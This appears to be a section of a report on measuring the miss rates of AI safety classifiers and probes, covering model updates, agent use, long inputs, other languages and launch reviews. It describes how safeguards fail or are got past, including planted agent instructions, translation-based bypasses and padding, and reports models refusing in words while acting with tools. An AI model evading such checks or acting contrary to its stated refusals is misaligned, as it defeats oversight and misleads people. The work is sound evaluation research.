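A company can use the same method before it relies on a new classifier. In a silent trial, the classifier scores live traffic but its labels trigger no action. The team groups the traffic by score, has people label a random sample from each group, and estimates the misses. If it samples posts on both sides of the planned threshold, it can use one set of labels to estimate the false negative and false positive rates at every threshold. The team can then choose a threshold and confirm its error rates on a fresh sample.

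A silent trial also shows how people behave when nothing blocks them. Once a guardrail is on, some users reword their requests until one gets through, so the mix of cases changes. This is a reason to repeat the measurement after launch.

The drawback is that the new classifier protects nobody during the trial. The company should leave any existing guardrail on and record what it stops, since those cases belong in the count too. Reviewers who find a message from someone in danger, as they may when testing a crisis classifier, also need a way to get that person help.

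A new product has no live traffic, so the company would have to start with a limited release. OpenAI first opened ChatGPT Health to a small group, which could have provided a sample of live traffic. The main problem is that a limited release may contain too few true cases. If one conversation in 1,000 is a true case, a release with 50,000 conversations contains about 50. Even if the team found all 50 and the classifier had missed 10, the 95% interval for the false negative rate would run from 10% to 34%. Early users may also differ from later ones. For rare harms, a limited release can reveal kinds of cases that the prepared test set lacks, but the company will still need that test set for a precise estimate.

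### Cost, privacy and reviewers' welfare

Wei and colleagues treat the burden of reporting as a legal question, because a burdensome duty interferes with a company's freedom to do business and has to be proportionate. If each label took 30 seconds (an invented figure), the 47,500 labels in the example would take about 400 hours. Labeling that many items in each of 24 languages would take about 9,500 hours, and a platform with several classifiers would need more.

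A company the size of Facebook can afford this. Facebook, YouTube and Snap already estimate how common violations are on their services, and the Commission's template requires platforms to describe how much violating content users were exposed to. A platform that samples content to do this already has many of the labels it needs to estimate recall. Cost is a stronger objection for small companies, but the Act exempts micro and small enterprises from these reports unless they run a very large platform.

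Privacy is harder to deal with. Nearly all the posts in the sample are harmless, and the people who wrote them did nothing to attract attention. Reviewing their posts is a small intrusion if the posts are public, but a serious one if they are private messages or conversations with a chatbot. Voluntary scanning of messages for abuse images already needs its own exception in EU privacy law. A company can remove names and account details before review, or recruit users who agree to have their conversations sampled. Recruiting volunteers protects privacy but can make the estimate less accurate, because they may behave differently from other users. Stratified sampling helps a little, because fewer posts have to be reviewed to reach the same precision.

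Disturbing material can harm reviewers, but sampling unflagged posts exposes them to relatively little of it. In the example, 1,000 flagged posts contain 800 violations, while 1,000 random unflagged posts contain one. With stratified sampling, reviewers would see about 320 violations in 47,500 posts, compared with about 96 in 96,000 random posts. Both numbers are far below the 1,600 violations among the flagged posts that reviewers may have to check anyway. Even a few hundred child abuse images would be a heavy burden, however, and the company should limit how many each person sees.

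### Ofcom's criteria in the UK

In the UK, the regulator Ofcom focuses more on how services set up their detection tools than on published error figures. Its code of practice on illegal content has been in force since March 2025 under the Online Safety Act. For tools that match uploads against known child abuse images, the code recommends that services choose settings that strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall.

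In June 2025, Ofcom proposed similar criteria for "proactive technology" more broadly, including classifiers that look for new abuse images, fraud, and content that encourages suicide. The proposal set no minimum precision or recall, and as a consultation draft it had no legal force. Such criteria take effect only after Ofcom puts them in a code and the code goes through Parliament. Even then, a service may protect its users in another way, but the law treats a service that follows the code as having met the corresponding duty.

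The EU's approach gives the public numbers but sets no standard for how good they must be. Ofcom's approach gives a service a reason to consider misses when it sets a threshold, but outsiders may never see the result. Both approaches depend on examining some of the content the classifier didn't flag, because a service can't balance precision against recall without doing so.

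## Classifiers reused on a new model or task

A sample of unflagged posts gives a company the false negative rate of one classifier, at one threshold, on what its users wrote that month. If the company later updates the underlying model, opens the product in new countries or connects it to tools while keeping the same classifier, that rate is still correct for the old set-up but doesn't describe the new one.

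### A frozen probe on an updated model

Probes are small safety classifiers that read the main model's activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes Google uses in Gemini against cyberattacks. Some of OpenAI's topic filters for GPT-5.6 work in a similar way.

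A probe learns to recognize harmful prompts from one model's internal activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when the model is updated but the probe is not. They trained each probe on harmful and harmless prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the probe and threshold. Then they replaced the model with its successor and ran the same test prompts again. They did this for 16 public updates of open models and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

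They counted the guardrail as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubled (it "fails closed") or fell by at least half (it "fails open"). The guardrail was damaged in 11 of the 18 comparisons, failing closed in ten and open in one. The table shows four of the 18, with false negative rates calculated from the published recall.

| Update | False positive rate | False negative rate before | False negative rate after | AUROC before and after |
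|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% to 15.12% | 60.4% | 20.9% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | About tripled | 58.0% | 43.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one later training step | Almost unchanged | 17.1% | 16.3% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 26.2% | 63.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In all ten comparisons where the probe failed closed, it caught more harmful prompts than before but also flagged more harmless ones. The last row is more worrying because the probe went from missing about a quarter of harmful prompts to missing nearly two thirds, while its false alarms almost disappeared. A company that tracked only complaints from blocked users would probably mistake this for an improvement.

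Shire and Kim warn against generalising from a single case, and the count of 11 in 18 also needs careful interpretation. Eight of the comparisons replaced one instruction-tuned model with another, which is closest to what happens in a product. Of those eight, one failed closed, one failed open and six stayed within the limits. Nine of the other ten failed closed, but most of them replaced a raw base model with its chat version, which is a much bigger change. The two groups also differ in data and input format. The study also assumes a frozen probe, but a company might retrain its probes for every new model.

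Even a small update to the main model can change a probe's error rate, though. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model for just 25 steps on a safety dataset, and the probe's false positive rate rose to 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. They did only one training run per dataset, but the results suggest that an update meant to make the main model safer can raise the probe's false positive rate more than an ordinary update does.

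### Why the ranking score stays steady

AUROC, the last column above, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update moves every score by the same amount, even though the false negative rate at a fixed threshold can change.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts.

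| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 25% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 63% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 5% | 0.983 |

The middle row is invented, but it comes remarkably close to the Mistral update that failed open.

Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. For nine of the updates, Shire and Kim predicted in advance that the mean and spread of the harmless scores would account for most of the change in the false positive rate. The mean and spread together accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons across the models' layers, while a shift in the mean alone did so in 46.

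AUROC is therefore a poor way to detect whether an update has damaged a probe. It changed by at most 0.006 in each of the 18 comparisons, and a published test for stale probes, which uses AUROC, flagged none of them. In the first group of updates, a similar AUROC rule caught 1.9% of the damaged cases across all the layers tested. A check that estimated the new false positive rate from stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% and correctly cleared 89.8% of the undamaged cases.

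### What a new threshold repairs

The obvious repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. It takes one pass over about 1,000 prompts and no new labels. Shire and Kim report this for nine comparisons, and the false positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target in every one. (The Mistral update that failed open was not among the nine.)

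The repair doesn't necessarily restore the old false negative rate. In the first row of the table of updates, the probe missed 60.4% of harmful prompts before the update, 20.9% after it, and 64.9% with the new threshold. On the second dataset, the miss rate was 28.7% before the same update and 37.4% after the repair. In the other seven comparisons, the final miss rate was close to the original or better. To check whether the repair has restored the old rate, a company also has to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model.

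The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a reference set of 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe missed more than 98% of harmful prompts.

### From harmful text to agent actions

An update changes the model that a classifier monitors. A team can also leave both unchanged and use the classifier for a different task. For example, it might use a classifier built to recognise harmful text to check an agent, a model that acts through tools such as email or a bank account.

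*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) evaluated Llama Guard 3, Meta's content classifier, on two agent tests. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, it missed 15% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant commands in the material an agent reads, its miss rate was about three times as high, at 46%, while its false alarm rate was nearly the same, at 10%.

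Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful content covers only part of what an agent mustn't do. An instruction to send a payment doesn't look dangerous the way a command to wipe a disk does, and whether it is a violation depends on who gave it. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a rival tool, similarly criticizes Llama Guard because its verdict on a command to delete everything depends on the surrounding words and doesn't account for the deletion being irreversible.

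The 46% miss rate is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it comes from only 35 planted instructions, of which Llama Guard missed about 16 (95% interval roughly 29% to 63%). Llama Guard also received each instruction without the conversation or web page it came from. Some of the instructions are violations only because an attacker wrote them, which isn't evident from the sentence alone. Other models partly separated the planted instructions from the users' own (AUROC from 0.66 to 0.86), so the sentences do contain some clues.

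Ray tested the effect of the missing context separately, on other models. He took 123 tool calls and made two versions of each, identical except that the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted material in the other. A classifier that saw only the action would rank the unauthorised version as riskier half the time, by chance. Given the context, a model with 3 billion parameters ranked it as riskier 56% of the time, and one with 7 billion did so 97% of the time. So a team that moves a content classifier to an agent has to change the classifier's input, and probably needs a model that can use it.

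The main model's own refusals may not make up for a weak classifier. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out with a tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models' behaviour with tools did not match their refusals in chat for up to 66% of the refused requests. A refusal rate measured in chat is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent.

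### Longer conversations

Even on the same task, a classifier can miss more harmful text when inputs are longer than those in the test. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short samples of harmful text in harmless Wikipedia passages and measured 15 configurations of guard models at different total lengths. Average recall fell by about 50 percentage points as the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

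| False negative rate | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33.9% | 74.1% | 85.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.6% | 86.3% | 99.9% |

False alarms rose by only about one point on average, so monitoring them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Most of the loss in recall comes from diluting the harmful text with harmless text. When Chen and colleagues padded the harmful sample to 32,768 words with copies of itself, recall fell by 18 points, compared with 51 when they padded it with Wikipedia text. Real conversations probably lie in between, because a user with a harmful aim may return to it many times. WildGuard's recall also fell because, at the greatest length, about 40% of its outputs were not valid verdicts, and the researchers counted these as errors. In a product, the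 effect of an invalid verdict would depend on whether it blocks the message or lets it through.

Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one improved detection, but it changes the operating point again. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 47% of harmless texts split into 64 pieces.

Kramár and colleagues met the same problem with probes trained on short prompts. Averaging a probe's signal over a long text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, so they designed probes that use the highest-scoring part. They left long prompts out of the training data because including them raised training costs more than tenfold, but they put long attacks in the test. That is a sound way to save money, since the test shows whether the probes work on long prompts anyway. Their probes did better on long prompts but remained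 vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### Other languages

The evidence on language is more mixed. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated the user's request in 1,220 agent steps into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left everything else unchanged, including the tool calls, so any systematic change in a guard's verdicts comes from the language. The largest drop in recall among 19 guards was 7.4 points, for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. No guard with 12 billion parameters or more lost a significant amount of recall, though several blocked more harmless steps. The largest commercial models shifted by about one point at most.

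(Both researchers work at a security company, which has some interest in finding a problem, but most of these effects are small.)

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when the researchers withheld the request. It evidently wasn't using the request, so translating it had no effect. A guard that ignores the request may be adequate for spotting dangerous actions, but it can't detect whether the user asked for a payment.

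The harmful material stayed in its original language in this test, and translating it can weaken safeguards far more. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that when a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Two guard models from 2025 are described as covering 17 and 119 languages, but their multilingual training data relies substantially on machine translation from English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), written by one guard's developers, concedes that English benchmarks can't certify performance in other languages.

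Training a classifier on more languages doesn't guarantee that it works in them. *HerHealthEval* (2026) describes a model that sorts messages about women's health by urgency. After multilingual fine-tuning, it labelled about 173 of 174 "see a doctor" cases as routine in both French and Arabic. Its consistency score in French rose from 0.54 to 0.98 because it gave nearly every message the same label. Further training aimed at the missed cases cut the miss rate to 57% in French and 56% in Arabic, slightly lower than before any fine-tuning.

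### When old evidence still counts

A company can reuse an old false negative rate if the classifier version, the threshold, the inputs and the policy are all the same. A probe's inputs are the main model's activations, so a new main model changes them even if users type the same messages. For a classifier that checks outputs, a new main model changes the mix of outputs, as the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 did. A classifier that reads only the user's messages is less affected, at least until the product attracts different users.

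The inputs also have to reach the classifier. Omni-moderation's category for sexual content involving minors, for example, doesn't cover images. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful text, and a company adds a voice feature without connecting it to the classifier. If 20% of harmful requests now arrive by voice, the product misses 24% of harmful requests (20% + 5% × 80%), even though the classifier still misses only 5% when tested on text.

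If something has changed, the company needs to test whether the classifier still catches the harmful cases it caught before. It can take 300 independent harmful cases that the old set-up caught and run them through the new one. If the new set-up catches them all, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it misses less than about 1% of such cases. The cases have to reflect the change, so a team launching in Turkey needs harmful messages in Turkish, preferably written by Turkish speakers.

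Repeating this for every update is worth the effort, even though many of the changes above turned out to be harmless. Six of the eight updates between instruction-tuned models left the probe's false positive rate within the limits, and most large guards handled translated requests well. But the AUROC scores did not show which updates were harmful, and once a company has labelled its test cases, running them again takes little work.

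## Checking a classifier's evidence before launch

A company can rerun labelled cases only if it has collected them. A reviewer can find out whether it has by asking a few questions about the evidence before launch. The example used throughout this section, including its numbers, is invented.

### An invented launch file

A company is about to release a homework chatbot for teenagers and expects two million messages a month. A self-harm classifier checks each message, and if it flags one, the app shows a banner with a crisis line below the chatbot's reply. The launch file lists 99% accuracy on 5,000 test messages, 92% precision and a passed red-team exercise, in which testers attacked the product to find weaknesses, but it doesn't include a false negative rate.

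An accuracy of 99% on 5,000 messages means 50 errors, which could be almost all misses or mostly false alarms. Every row below is consistent with the file.

| True cases in the test | Caught | Missed | False alarms | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 23 | 48 | 2 | 68% |
| 92 | 46 | 46 | 4 | 50% |
| 260 | 230 | 30 | 20 | 12% |
| 470 | 460 | 10 | 40 | 2% |

The reviewer asks how many true cases the team tested. The team tested 92, and the classifier missed half of them, a false negative rate of 50% (95% interval about 39% to 61%).

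### What the other questions turn up

The reviewer asks what counts as a true case and learns that the team counted only explicit statements of a plan to self-harm. It labelled as harmless a message from a student who wrote that their family would be better off without them. Google's developer guide *Evaluate model and system for safety* warns that subtle examples are harder for safeguards to catch than explicit ones, so a wider definition would probably raise the miss rate. The team needs a written definition before labelling starts, and it has to cover the borderline cases of a homework product. For example, an essay about suicide in *Hamlet* shouldn't trigger the banner.

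One developer had labelled all the messages with the classifier's verdicts visible. The reviewer asks two school counsellors to relabel 500 of the 4,904 messages that both the developer and the classifier had passed, without showing them the verdicts. They find two true cases. Scaled to all 4,904 messages, that suggests about 20 more misses and a false negative rate of about 59%, though an estimate based on two messages is very rough.

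The team ran the test at a threshold of 0.8, but the launch settings use 0.9 because early testers complained about banners under their *Hamlet* essays. At 0.9, the classifier may miss more than the 50% it missed in the test. The team has also retrained the classifier since the test, so the result is for an older version. And the test contained only typed text, although students can submit photos of their homework.

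The red-team exercise doesn't fill any of these gaps. For a week, employees tried to get instructions for self-harm out of the chatbot, and it refused. This is useful evidence about how the main model responds to hostile users, but a teenager in distress usually isn't trying to get round a safeguard. The result also doesn't show whether the classifier worked, because the chatbot could have refused even if the classifier had missed every message.

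NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook that accompanies the US standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, suggests measuring the false positive and false negative rates in the context where the product will run. It also suggests recording how the test conditions differed from that context. But measuring these rates is one suggestion in a very long list, and the playbook's own questions for teams give accuracy as their example of a performance metric. A team could follow much of the playbook and still leave the false negative rate out of its evidence file.

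### When the classifier doesn't answer in time

Last, the reviewer asks what happens if the classifier is slow or down. In the homework app, the reply goes out after half a second even if the classifier hasn't returned a verdict, and in that case no banner appears.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter for its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered. The response carries the normal success code, and only an error message inside it shows that the filter didn't run. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message, but a team that monitors only failed requests would miss this. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a setting that lets developers block a request if the moderation service fails.

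A timeout has the same effect on the user as a miss, but timeouts don't show up when the classifier is tested on a file of messages. Suppose the classifier times out on 2% of true cases and misses 4% of the rest. The guardrail then misses 2% + (98% × 4%), or 5.9%. If distressed students write longer messages and the classifier times out on 10% of those, the guardrail misses 13.6% of them.

Blocking the message is a poor solution because a teenager who has just written about suicide would get an error. The app could instead show the banner whenever the classifier fails to answer, but with timeouts on 2% of all messages, that would add about 40,000 unneeded banners a month. It could avoid these by letting the classifier finish and adding the banner a few seconds late, though such a delay wouldn't work for a block on harmful text. NIST suggests testing systems under high load and recording the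 conditions in which they fail safely, so the team first has to decide what "safely" means for this app.

### Setting the limit

A miss rate of 50% is too high for this product, but the reviewer still needs a limit to judge the next test against. In UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, setting such a limit is the first of five steps. The developer states what the safeguards have to achieve before gathering evidence that they do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies this to a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a maximum level of expected harm and doesn't deploy the assistant if its estimated risk exceeds that level.

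The homework company can also set a limit on the false negative rate based on the harm from missed messages. If one message in 10,000 is a true case, there will be 200 a month, and each percentage point of the false negative rate means two missed messages a month. Suppose the company and its clinical advisers decide that, given the product's other protections, they can accept at most ten a month, which is a limit of 5%. The next table shows how many false alarms that limit would produce, using rates the team might find at four thresholds.

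| Threshold | False negative rate | True cases missed per month | Unneeded banners per month | Extra banners per extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 100 | 2,000 | |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40 | 10,000 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 4 | 40,000 | 833 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2 | 160,000 | 60,000 |

A threshold of 0.2 meets the limit, and 2% of messages would get a banner they don't need. Going down to 0.1 would catch two more true cases a month at a cost of 120,000 more banners. If the advisers think a miss is about as bad as 5,000 unneeded banners, they should choose 0.2. (In the first row, the file's 92% precision has fallen to about 5% at this prevalence.)

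The answer depends heavily on what the guardrail does. An unneeded banner is a small nuisance, though students may start to ignore banners that appear too often. If the app phoned the student's parents, a false alarm could do real harm, and the advisers might accept only 100 false alarms for each extra true case. Then even a move from 0.8 to 0.5 would add too many false alarms, and no threshold would satisfy both conditions. The company could show a banner at 0.2 and reserve the phone call for messages that a person has checked.

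### How many true cases are enough

With a limit of 5%, the team can work out how many true cases it needs. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, 59 true cases without a miss show with 95% confidence that the false negative rate is below 5%. If the team wants to allow m misses, it needs the smallest n for which a classifier at the limit would have m or fewer misses less than 5% of the time:

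Σₖ₌₀ᵐ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For three misses, n is 153.

| True cases tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 63% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 76% |

All four tests are equally likely to reject a classifier that misses 5% of cases, but the larger tests are much less likely to reject a good one. With only 59 cases, a classifier that misses 2% would fail more than two times in three.

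The team has to choose its row before the test. If it starts with 59 cases and keeps adding more after misses, up to 153, a classifier that misses 5% of cases has about an 11% chance of passing at some point.

Suppose the team sets the threshold to 0.2, collects 153 new true cases and gets three misses, so the classifier passes. But all three misses were among the 13 messages in Spanish. The miss rate in Spanish is 23%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 54%, even though the overall rate is only 2%. Each group that matters therefore needs at least 59 true cases of its own. For this product, the groups might be younger students, Spanish speakers, and students who write indirectly or in slang.

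Testing five groups separately, with 59 true cases each and no misses allowed, takes 295 cases. A classifier that misses 1% of cases in every group would have a 5% chance of passing all five tests. With 153 cases per group and three misses allowed, its chance rises to 70%, but the team needs 765 cases. The team doesn't have to make each test stricter to account for running five, because the product launches only if every group passes.

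If a small company cannot find 153 suitable messages from Spanish-speaking teenagers, it can report the smaller count and the wide interval, and either delay the Spanish launch or show the banner more readily in Spanish.

### Practices that expose a gap

A careful reviewer found the problems in this file, but a company can't rely on always having one. Several routine practices would have exposed at least some of the problems.

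| Practice | Failure it catches | Failure it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A required field for misses over true cases | A file without a miss rate, or with one based on a handful of cases | A miss rate based on easy cases or wrong labels |
| A held-out test set | A classifier that does well only on examples from its training | Kinds of message that the test set lacks |
| Known cases planted in the live system | Timeouts, unconnected inputs, a wrong threshold, a broken banner | Kinds of message that nobody planted |
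| Tests with the other safeguards off | A weak classifier behind a careful main model | Safeguards that miss the same messages |
| Independent reviewers | Convenient definitions and labels | Problems in material they don't get to see |
| Staged release | Kinds of message that nobody thought to test | Very rare cases, and misses that nobody reports |
| An expiry date on the evidence | An old result reused for a changed product | A change that happens before the date |

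The required field takes the least effort. The homework team would have had to write "46 / 92", and a reviewer could object to that, or to an empty box, without statistical training. NIST suggests that organisations record the risks they won't measure and justify leaving them out, so a team that left the box empty would at least have to explain why.

At Google, developers run development evaluations throughout training to see how close a model is to its launch criteria. A group outside the development team runs separate assurance evaluations at major milestones, on strictly managed held-out data, and passes only high-level findings back. If developers saw the individual misses, they could train on them, and the next result on the same data would overstate the product's performance. The homework team would learn only that its classifier is weak on indirect messages, and would have to write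 its own examples to fix that weakness.

Planted cases test the whole route from the message to the banner. The team takes messages that the classifier catches when tested alone, sends them from ordinary-looking accounts in the finished app, and checks that the banner appears. If the app loses 5% of banners at random, a test with 59 planted messages has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing banner. Some messages should be sent as photographs and uploaded files, since a route may have no screening. API7, which makes software that passes requests to AI models, warns in its documentation that its guardrails never check files uploaded through one route, whatever the settings. The team should also plant messages at busy times and while it deliberately slows the classifier down. Any staff who respond to flagged students need to know which accounts are fake, but the software mustn't treat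 those accounts differently.

It is important to test the classifier with the other safeguards off because a good main model can make a bad classifier's misses hard to see. Suppose the homework chatbot's replies include a crisis number in 95% of true cases, and the classifier misses half of them. If these failures are independent, only 2.5% of students in crisis get neither the number nor the banner, so the results of testing the whole product look reassuring. If a later model gives the number in only 80% of cases, the share who get neither rises to 10%.

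UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends testing parts of a system separately and combining the results, partly because testing everything at once is hard. Clymer and colleagues describe how this could work for account bans. Constant bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. The main evaluation in their proposal still tests the classifiers together with the main model's refusals, so it wouldn't measure the classifiers' own miss rate. To test an output classifier alone, a team needs harmful outputs to run it on. These could come from a version of the main model trained to answer every request, which Clymer and colleagues use to measure risk without safeguards.

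Independent reviewers can be outsiders or employees from another team. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, points out that a company assessing its own system benefits from access to the relevant material, and considers both self-assessments and independent assessments important. NIST recommends separate testing teams and suggests checking whether testers have an incentive to find problems. At the homework company, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date would have a reason not to ask for the 92.

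A staged release is of limited use for this product because, if the company opened the app to 1% of its expected users, the first month would contain only about two true cases.

The evidence needs to expire when the classifier changes, as well as after a set time. Clymer and colleagues have their developer forecast risk one month ahead, and they admit that the month is an arbitrary stand-in for the time it would take to respond to a problem. Their developer also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours to block new attacks, so a measured miss rate would be out of date within a day unless the test ran automatically. A team that rents its classifier may not control when it changes. Mistral, for example, intends to keep improving its moderation model and warns that customers who built rules on its scores may have to recalibrate them. For the homework app, the evidence could expire after three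 months or at any change to the classifier, threshold or input types, whichever comes first.

There is still little international guidance on these practices. NAAIMES (2026), a document from a network of public AI institutes, explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. UK AISI (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance on best practice. The UK's own guidance is more useful, although it was written for safeguards against people who try to misuse a model. Much of it applies to a crisis classifier, but its central measure, the effort needed to get past the safeguards, does not.

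### Whether reviews change launches

There is little public evidence that reviews of this kind change launch decisions. The UK government says that AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", without naming a launch that a review delayed or stopped. The cases above give clearer evidence that reviews change safeguards. For example, OpenAI patched the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in ChatGPT agent before releasing the product. A miss rate may have counted against launching ChatGPT's adult mode, but OpenAI publicly gave other reasons.

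Companies' published procedures don't show what happens when a review of a model goes badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, but work like this can compare only what the companies have promised. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card. A spokesperson said that assurance evaluations had taken place before the release and that a report was coming. Until the report came, outsiders had only Google's word that the tests had happened and couldn't tell whether they had affected anything.

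Successful reviews leave few public traces. If a reviewer sends a classifier back and the team fixes it, the company has little incentive to publish the failed version. Without naming products, it could still publish how many launches it reviewed in a year and how many it delayed or changed because of a classifier's miss rate. Until companies publish such figures, the case for reviews rests mainly on evidence that they find errors. That is a good reason to do them, but it doesn't prove that managers will act on the errors found.

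### The objection that teams will pick easy cases

A numerical limit gives a team a reason to choose test cases that its classifier will catch. Suppose the homework classifier misses 1% of explicit messages and 20% of indirect ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it misses 10.5% and fails. If the team cuts the share of indirect messages to 10%, the miss rate falls to 2.9% without any change to the classifier. An honest team could also do this, because explicit messages are easier to find and label.

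The objection is right about the incentive, but dropping the limit wouldn't remove it. The homework team had no limit and still produced a file that made a classifier with a 50% miss rate look excellent. A required count at least makes the choice of cases visible, so a reviewer can ask how many were indirect. If indirect messages need their own 153 cases, the classifier would miss about 31 of them and fail, however many explicit messages the team added.

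It also helps if the developers can't choose or see the test cases. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, and Google couldn't see the test prompts. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and text. Closed servers for abuse images would work similarly. A small company could pay a few counsellors to write the cases and keep them from the developers.

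Outside authors can instead make the measured miss rate too high. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have an incentive to show as much risk as possible, which is sensible when the threat is a determined attacker. But if the counsellors are paid for every miss, they will write the most obscure messages they can think of, and the miss rate will be higher than it would be in real use. The homework company would do better to have the counsellors write one set of messages that resembles what students send, apply the 5% limit to that set, and report results on a separate set of hard cases.
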